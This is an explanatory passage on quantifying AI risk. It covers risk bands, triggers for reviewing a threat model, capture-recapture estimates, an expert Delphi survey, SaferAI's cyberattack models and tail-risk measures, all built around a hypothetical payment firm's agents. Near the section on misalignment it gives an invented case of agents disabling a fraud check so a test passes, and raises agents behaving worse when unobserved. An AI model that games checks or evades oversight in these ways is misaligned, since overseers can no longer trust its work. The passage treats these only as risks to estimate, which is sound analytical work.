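The word "given" matters because, in the attack tree, the chance that review misses a package depends on what caused the package. An assessor who used a single miss rate for all causes would get 1.1% and not notice the problem with the reviewer. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to log their assumptions and evidence, so a coworker could at least see the single rate and question it.

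Team members place each risk in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands instead of giving exact figures. The most likely band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the least likely covers odds below one in a trillion. Members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. A report card then shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects.

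Bands make it harder to claim more precision than the evidence supports, but they can hide useful differences. A band from 1% to 10% would contain both 1.1% and 1.7%, so the firm couldn't use it to decide whether to replace its reviewing model. Showing the highest level can also make ten scenarios at that level look like one, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each level.

Carlucci and colleagues are more sceptical about numbers. They argue that estimating the risk of loss of control step by step fails because there is no established way to split it into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of whether a model would try to cause it. Wisakanto and colleagues reply in effect that decision-makers need some estimate, and that a rough one is more useful than a precise one if it addresses the right question and the precise one doesn't.

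The best choice for the payment firm depends on the scenario. The firm can count bug reports and test its reviewers with deliberately faulty packages, so it would have some basis for estimating the probability of a malicious package. It has no comparable data for the common fault, so a band for that fault would mostly record someone's opinion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many risks in less detail, and their workbook was still an early version in initial user testing. The workbook is more useful for finding gaps and recording assumptions than for producing accurate probabilities.

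### When to reopen the threat model

Many firms would review a threat model like this once a year, but the capabilities of leading models can change a lot in that time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

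A firm that reviewed its threat model in May could reasonably have assumed that its agents would struggle in a system nobody had explained to them. Four months later that assumption was unsafe, and the next annual review was still eight months away. The benchmark is an imperfect guide to the risk, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a company's network. But an agent would also need to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves to get round the firm's controls.

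The software around the model also affected its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort setting. A firm that improves its agents' memory or raises their effort setting may therefore need a new review even if it hasn't changed the model.

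Forecasts of AI progress have been an unreliable basis for scheduling reviews in advance. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and only slightly.

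Other reviews found that forecasters did better, or that they erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts for that year mostly good. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. That result is the most relevant to a firm worried about its agents breaking into systems. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

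A new model or permission may arrive earlier or later than forecast, so the firm should have each arrival trigger a review. The review should take place before the agents start using the new model or permission.

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The model | Scenarios set one or two generations away, and whether the reviewer shares the new model's faults |
| Memory, reasoning effort or other software around the model | The same scenarios, with new tests of what the agents can do |
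| A permission, tool or credential | New paths it opens, including in combination with existing access |
| An incident at another firm | Scenarios whose evidence was only a test or an argument |
| The share of changes under review falls below a set minimum | Human oversight, and every safeguard that relies on review |
| Three months pass | Exceptions, disabled alerts and old notes that have built up |

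The last row is there because drift has no starting event. Of the patterns Carlucci and colleagues describe, a new model is easy to use as a trigger, but the slow weakening of several controls at once is not. People would look for that only if checks were scheduled regularly.

### Estimating what everyone missed

No review can show directly which scenarios are missing from the register, but a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many. Biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains how software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many defects remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

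Suppose two teams independently list threats to the example agent. One finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of everything there was to find, its 15 scenarios imply a total of 30. In general, with n₁ and n₂ scenarios on the two lists and m on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

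The teams have found 25 different scenarios between them, so about five are still missing.

The estimate fails if the lists aren't independent. Suppose both teams prepared by reading OWASP's ten entries, and this increased their overlap from 10 scenarios to 14. The estimated total falls to about 21. Together the teams have found 21 scenarios, fewer than before, but their lists appear almost complete because the shared reading made them more similar.

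Teams that look in different places cause the opposite error. If a security team considers only attackers and an alignment team considers only uninstructed actions, they might share just two scenarios. The estimated total would then be 150, with 117 missing, but those figures would reflect how the teams divided the work more than how much they overlooked. The firm would get a better estimate from two mixed teams that each cover all six kinds of asset.

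Even teams that never communicate can produce dependent lists, because some scenarios are hard for everyone to think of. Suppose there are 25 obvious scenarios, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, each of which it has a 10% chance of finding. On average, two teams would find 30 scenarios each and share 17. The formula would then estimate a total of about 53, which suggests that the two lists together miss about 10 scenarios, when they actually miss 82.

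Research on software inspection suggests that these problems are common. *Towards Confidence with Capture-recapture Estimation* (Rong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found dependence between inspectors in most of its datasets, and the size of the error was strongly related to the amount of dependence. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. More elaborate models allow for correlation, but two lists alone contain no information about how dependent they are.

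Threats also have less clear boundaries than animals or defects. If the firm decides that two of the ten shared scenarios are different, the estimated number missing rises from five to about ten. New models and permissions add scenarios while the teams are still working.

The firm can still use the calculation as a one-sided test. If the lists from two mixed teams overlap very little, the teams should keep looking. If the lists overlap a lot, the firm has learned only that the teams think alike. It could then ask someone with a different background, such as a customer or a fraud investigator, to make another list before seeing the first two.

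## Putting numbers on threats: a survey of 272 experts and step-by-step attack models

The payment firm has to decide which scenarios in its register to deal with first. To do this, it needs estimates of likelihood and cost, but most AI threats lack a long record of past losses from which to calculate them. Researchers have mostly relied on expert judgement instead. Some have asked many specialists about broad risks, and others have asked a few about the individual steps of one attack.

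### Three rounds of questions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of MIT's AI Risk Repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts understood a question differently. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

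Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. For example, an expert might put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. If the levels count as 1 to 5, this expert's mean severity is

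(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15

Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts answered once assuming "business as usual", where nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards, and again assuming "pragmatic mitigations", where organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

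These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
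| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or hacking, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit both categories.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

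1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They didn't ask for a joint probability, and they think catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so the same biological attack could count towards two of the 18 figures.

### What mitigations changed

Pragmatic mitigations reduced the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Their effect on the chance of catastrophe varied more across risks. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, and from misalignment by 8 points to 9%. It fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, the same as for environmental harm. It was 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation, and stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

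Competition between developers may be the most fixable of the serious problems, but Saeri and colleagues point out that the larger risks also had more room to fall. They described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a modest reporting rule and another a strict licensing system. They also didn't ask what the mitigations would cost. The results are better evidence that experts expect considerable danger to remain after sensible efforts than evidence that any particular policy would work.

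In a separate question, every expert could choose up to three risks that most concerned them. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other risk. Overreliance, which includes trusting an AI system too much, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The rankings may differ because experts could choose risks outside their own field, where a prominent danger may seem larger. Experts may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

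The low severity ranking is a poor reason for the payment firm to ignore overreliance. An engineer who trusts an agent's false summary could ruin the firm, even though the loss would not affect a worldwide estimate of severity.

### Why mean severity is not expected loss

The five levels look evenly spaced, but the losses they describe are not.

| Level | Financial loss | Deaths | Midpoint used below |
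|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under $10,000 | None | Close to zero |
| 2. Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | None | $100,000 |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 | $10 million |
| 4. Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million | $1 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | More than 1 million | $1 trillion |

The last column gives the geometric midpoint of each range, which is the square root of its two ends multiplied together. For the severe level, √($100 million × $10 billion) is $1 billion. An ordinary midpoint would be about $5 billion, which is 50 times the bottom of the range but only half the top.

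Each level adds one point to the severity score, but from the minor level upwards, each step multiplies the loss by 100, except the last, which multiplies it by 1,000. Mean severity is therefore closer to the average number of zeros in the loss than to the average loss. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another has an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected loss is $10 million for the first and $500 billion for the second.

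The same thing happens with the survey's figures. A 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information contributes

0.128 × $1 trillion = $128 billion

Even if the other 87.2% of the probability were all at the severe level, it would add less than $1 billion, so the top level determines the ranking by expected loss. Dangerous capabilities comes first at $215 billion, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at $210 billion, power centralisation at $180 billion, competitive dynamics at $166 billion and false information at $128 billion. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to fourth. The mean severity of dangerous capabilities is only about 1.5% higher than that of false information, but its expected loss is 68% higher.

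These dollar figures depend on a largely arbitrary choice of typical loss for each level, because Saeri and colleagues asked experts only for the probability of each level. If a typical catastrophe cost $100 billion, false information would contribute $12.8 billion. If it cost $10 trillion, false information would contribute $1.28 trillion. The top level has no upper limit. The geometric midpoint may also be too low as an average. If losses were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $100 billion and $10 trillion, their average would be about $2.15 trillion, because the largest losses pull the average up.

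Changing the midpoint for all risks together would not change their order, but catastrophes of different kinds may differ in size. If those caused by false information led to 1.7 times as much loss on average as those caused by dangerous capabilities, false information would have the higher expected loss. A factor of 1.7 is small in a category whose stated upper bound is 100 times its lower bound. Measures that focus on the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases), would also need the missing information about the size of the catastrophes.

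The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot test, experts pointed out that some harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose, and the loss would be converted to either $1 billion or $1 trillion.

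The scale also treats different kinds of harm as equal when they may not be. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which makes sense only if one death is as bad as a $100,000 loss. The start of the substantial level equates one death with a $1 million loss. Saeri and colleagues say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, but the scale puts all three in the same level. Experts could therefore give the same probability while thinking of harms that differ greatly in severity.

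### How far to trust the percentages

The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and some had nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to work on. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America.

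Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people selected for their accurate predictions) did. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference between these estimates and the survey's could come from definitions, because one tournament required 800 million deaths and the survey required one million. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. That is weak reassurance, since 20% and 2% are an order of magnitude apart. A 2% chance of a million deaths within five years would still justify serious effort, but a tenfold error in only some of the estimates would change the ranking.

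Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, even though their average severity scores were mostly close to "substantial". A mean can hide this disagreement, since ten experts who all say 12.8% have the same mean as nine who say 5% and one who says 83%. The intervals in the table show only how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

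Experts agreed more about who was highly vulnerable and who should act. They judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated finance, information and national security as the three most vulnerable sectors. The payment firm is therefore in a vulnerable sector, but it can't tell from this which of its own safeguards is worth paying for.

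### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built models that come closer to answering that kind of question. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model,

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

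Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is $50 million. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the loss would be about five times as large, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Modest increases in all four factors could therefore raise the loss more than a large increase in just one.

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps. They split each attack into steps using the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK, and keep only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 60% chance of gaining wider access, then a 70% chance of encrypting the files, the attack has a 21% chance of success.

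Nobody can model every attack, so the choice of scenarios matters. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They dropped the unrealistic ones and those where AI was unlikely to help much, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. The final nine range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state stealing secrets. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to test whether AI helps attackers move on to larger victims.

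For each scenario, the team first estimated losses in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They used historical data, much of it from before criminals had widely adopted AI, and asked a specialist to review the figures. Showing a reviewer existing figures risks anchoring, where the reviewer's own estimates stay too close to the numbers they have seen. To test for this, the team gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, who might still have accepted smaller errors.

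### Fifty estimates from each expert

The team then asked experts to estimate from benchmark results how AI would change each factor, because no experiment can measure how often a state spy agency succeeds with and without a chatbot. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. A typical question asked how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this on a single step of one attack.

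Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. This format is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters and made a second set of estimates. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 such estimates in each round.

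That work covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, in which criminals steal and encrypt files and demand payment. It took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

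Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible losses. Each run used only one expert's answers, so if that expert was pessimistic about every factor, the whole run reflected that pessimism.

### What the models found

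In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI models of October 2025 caused higher expected losses than attackers without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where AI can write personalised emails and collect information about the victim. Losses were generally much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI raised losses mainly by increasing the number of attacks, while in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

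Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. For espionage, they lowered several factors slightly, and these reductions multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline included a small chance of a very large loss and the new range left it out, the average would fall even if AI gave attackers no disadvantage. At least part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of the method.

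Comparing human and simulated experts on the small-firm ransomware scenario gives more reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figures gave a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

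The human experts' estimates also had problems. The correlation between how far an answer was from the group's and how wide a range the expert gave varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, although one would expect wider ranges for answers further from the group's. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, estimated a value with AI that was only a third of the value without it. The experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody had seen such a system in use.

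The authors advise against using the exact figures for decisions. SaferAI had not yet compared the models with real incidents when it published its later account. The models also assume that defenders do nothing new as attackers improve. The benchmarks will become less useful as AI models approach full marks, because the scores will no longer distinguish between the most capable ones.

### A range of averages

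The simulated range shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An expert who is certain that the average is $100 million could expect a loss of $100 million every year or one of $10 billion once a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme events are hard to estimate intuitively. They suggest modelling those events separately, and say that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

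*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates the risk from programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It combines a step-by-step model with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had enabled many more attackers to write the rare kind of exploit such worms need, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

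GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, but someone deciding whether to release a model can learn more from both figures than from an average alone. GovAI also drew on past worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya for its estimate. Past cases are much less help in estimating other catastrophes. Van der Merwe (2026), in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, found that a catastrophic attack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of the worst recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

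### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

A commenter on SaferAI's account argued that it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Experts estimating the total can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as more criminals attempting attacks that become very profitable, or companies and governments responding to very large losses. The commenter also objected to SaferAI's point that experts find it easier to agree on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with how the formula combines the steps, and the final figure doesn't show that disagreement.

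SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different attack. It cited older research in which breaking a question down improved estimates, but admitted it had not compared the two approaches for AI. It hopes to use both and check one against the other.

Both sides have a point. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 20%, the product is about six times too high, because 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. Errors compound like this when all the answers share a bias, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Treating the factors as independent causes a different error. If there are two equally likely futures, one with 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each and one with 300 costing $3 million each, the expected loss is $500 million. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives 200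 × $2 million, or $400 million, which is too low because attacks cost more in the future that has more of them.

Splitting an attack into steps also takes judgement. Murray and colleagues explain that very fine steps leave out routes an expert would otherwise have allowed for implicitly, and that experts may imagine different routes for different steps. The experts' answers can then combine into an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

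The steps still help anyone choosing a safeguard. A firm that halves an attacker's chance of getting in also halves the expected loss in that scenario, at least until attackers adapt, and it can compare this saving with the safeguard's cost. *Prioritization of Risks* doesn't allow this calculation, because its experts judged all weapons and cyberattacks together. But it is one of the few sources that puts cyberattacks, unemployment and false information on the same scale, however rough. Murray and colleagues' nine models can't even be added up into a figure for all cybercrime, since each describes a narrow type of attack. The survey is therefore more useful to a government deciding which areas deserve attention, and the models are more useful to a security team with a fixed budget.

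### Misalignment

The survey includes misalignment, and 125 of the experts listed it among their areas of expertise. They put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual. But misaligned systems can also cause the harms in the "dangerous capabilities" category, so neither category's figure measures misalignment alone. Averaging the experts' answers also doesn't resolve a deeper disagreement in their comments. Some thought that current kinds of AI have no goals of their own and that the risk was implausible, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

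SaferAI's published models cover only misuse. Murray and colleagues designed the method to extend to loss of control, but they note that loss of control has no real baseline. Criminals stole money before AI existed, so one can ask how much AI adds to theft, but misaligned AI has no pre-AI history to compare against. The number of attackers also has no obvious equivalent in loss of control. SaferAI has since described its work on loss of control as "more qualitative in nature". Carlucci and colleagues have similar doubts about splitting loss of control into steps.

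The difficulty is smaller for one specific action by one known agent. The payment firm could replace attackers and attempts with the number of tasks and the share of them that tempt an agent to misbehave. As an invented example, its agents complete 6,000 tasks a year. In one task out of 500, the fraud check stands in the way of passing a test. The agents disable it in 5% of those cases, the engineer misses the change 80% of the time, and each missed change costs €100,000. The expected yearly loss is

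6,000 × 1/500 × 0.05 × 0.8 × €100,000 = €48,000

The firm can get most of these numbers from its logs, from replays and from tests of the engineer, without a panel of experts. The multiplication would be wrong, though, if the agents behaved worse when nobody was likely to look. The firm could check for this by running the same replays with a note saying the engineer is on holiday.

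## Why expected loss and tail risk rank threats differently

The payment firm's expected loss from disabled fraud checks, €48,000 a year, is an average. Like the averages in the cyberattack models, it doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. A measure based on the worst years can rank the same threats differently.

Suppose the firm compares two threats from its agents. In threat A, faulty updates cause an average of 20 independent incidents a year, each costing $500,000. In threat B, every customer installs a corrupted package on the same night. This has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $5 billion. These figures are invented.

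### Three ways to measure a yearly loss

If L is the loss in a year, and it takes the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss is

E[L] = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + …

The expected loss is 20 × $500,000 = $10 million for A and 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million for B, so A ranks first.

Value at risk is the loss that a firm stays within in a chosen share of years, α:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

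At the 99% level, A's value at risk is $15.5 million, because fewer than one year in a hundred has more than 31 incidents. B's value at risk is zero at every level up to 99.9%, because B causes no loss in 99.9% of years. Above 99.9%, it is $5 billion.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of years. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) used it to choose investments with a lower risk of large losses. One can calculate it by trying different values of η and keeping the lowest result:

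CVaR(α) = minimum over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

For B at the 95% level, the lowest result comes at η = 0 and is $5 million / 0.05 = $100 million. Averaging the worst 5% of years directly gives the same figure, because B happens in 0.1% of all years and the other 4.9% have no loss from B, which makes the average one-fiftieth of $5 billion. For A, the worst 5% of years average almost 30 incidents, or about $15 million.

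| Measure | Threat A | Threat B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $5 million | A |
| Value at risk, 99% | $15.5 million | $0 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | about $15 million | $100 million | B |

Conditional value at risk is often loosely defined as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. That definition fails for B because its value at risk is zero, so the average would include every year and equal B's expected loss of $5 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dealt with loss distributions that have jumps like this, which are common when analysts work from a list of scenarios.

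The ranking is sensitive to B's probability. Doubling it to 1 in 500 makes the two expected losses equal at $10 million. Reducing it to about 1 in 6,700 makes the two conditional values at risk equal at $15 million. The measures disagree at any probability within that range and agree outside it. The range spans a factor of about 13, less than the gap between the surveyed experts' and the tournament forecasters' probability estimates for AI catastrophe.

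Value at risk has another flaw, which matters for a register of separate scenarios. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure should have. A loss that is never larger than another should not count as riskier, doubling every loss should double the risk, adding a fixed cost should increase the risk by exactly that cost, and the risk of two things together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk lacks the last property. Ten independent threats like B have a combined 99% value at risk of zero, but an eleventh raises it to $5 billion. A firm could therefore hide a danger by splitting it into enough entries, each with a value at risk of zero. Conditional value at risk has all four properties.

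### When the average itself is unstable

So far, each incident has had a known cost. Real losses vary, and some kinds vary so widely that a few huge cases determine the average. The Pareto distribution describes losses of this kind. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is

P(loss > x) = 1/xᵃ

and the mean is a/(a − 1) million dollars. The exponent a controls how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

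| Exponent | Mean | Value at risk, 95% | Conditional value at risk, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $22 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $15 million | $168 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $20 million | Infinite |

At an exponent of 1.1, half of the mean comes from losses above $1 billion, and only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A firm with records of 200 incidents would probably have no loss that large among them. Its average loss would then be about $5.5 million or less, at most about half the true mean, and the firm could not tell from its records that the largest losses were missing. One new incident could multiply the average several times.

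Conditional value at risk is even less stable here, since it depends entirely on the part of the distribution with the least data. Value at risk is much more stable, which is one reason banks have kept using it. It needs less data and is easier to check against later outcomes because it ignores how bad the worst cases are.

More data about ordinary cases doesn't determine the shape of the tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compared two distributions for how much the Earth would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one, a normal distribution, gave a 7 in 10 million chance of at least 10°C. The fat-tailed one, a Pareto distribution, gave a 1.4% chance, 20,000 times higher.

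### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are hard to avoid when the worst outcomes have no clear limit. He starts with an economy whose future growth follows a normal distribution. If economists knew its spread, they could calculate a finite value for protecting the future. In practice they have to estimate the spread from limited observations, and they can't rule out that it is very large. Accounting for this uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t, which has fat tails.

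As the collapses considered get worse, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of one more unit of consumption to people who have lost nearly everything rises exponentially. However much data the economists have, the rise in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability. The calculated amount that society should give up today to guarantee one unit of consumption in the future is therefore infinite.

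Weitzman avoided a literally infinite value by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a parameter, λ, for how much consumption society would give up to lower the chance of its own destruction. Under the dismal theorem, the value of protection grows without limit as λ grows. In practice, this value is finite but depends on λ, which nobody knows.

One of Weitzman's examples shows how much it depends on λ. With a moderate aversion to risk, and with today's consumption set at 1, the benefit of consuming an amount C instead of being destroyed is (1 + λ) − 1/C. Society faces a 0.5% chance of destruction and could remove it by giving up a share w of its consumption. The largest share worth giving up satisfies

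(1 + λ) − 1/(1 − w) = 0.995 × λ

If λ is 1,000, society should give up as much as 83% of its consumption. If λ is 100, the figure is 33%. Economists value an individual life at close to 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman thought the value for a whole civilisation was presumably much higher, but could not say how much.

Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail should have to justify the omission. He objected to treating a small and uncertain probability as if it were exactly zero. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes whose tail risks might deserve analysis, although he found climate change more worrying.

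### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, answered in several papers. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are limited. A draft from the following year explained why. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that a fat tail is not enough on its own. In a simplified version of the theorem, k is the exponent of the tail of economic collapses and r is people's aversion to risk. The value of protection is infinite only if

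r ≥ k + 1

Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. If k were 3, the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because every disaster in the sample struck only some countries, while others kept functioning and could trade or send aid. A record of national disasters can't show how fat the tail of global disasters is, and Weitzman's argument is about this kind of gap in experience.

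Nordhaus's other objections are harder to answer. If the harm of total collapse is unlimited, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. Nobody behaves this way, and it is hard to argue that they should. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect which policy a government chooses, even if they make up most of the estimated total harm.

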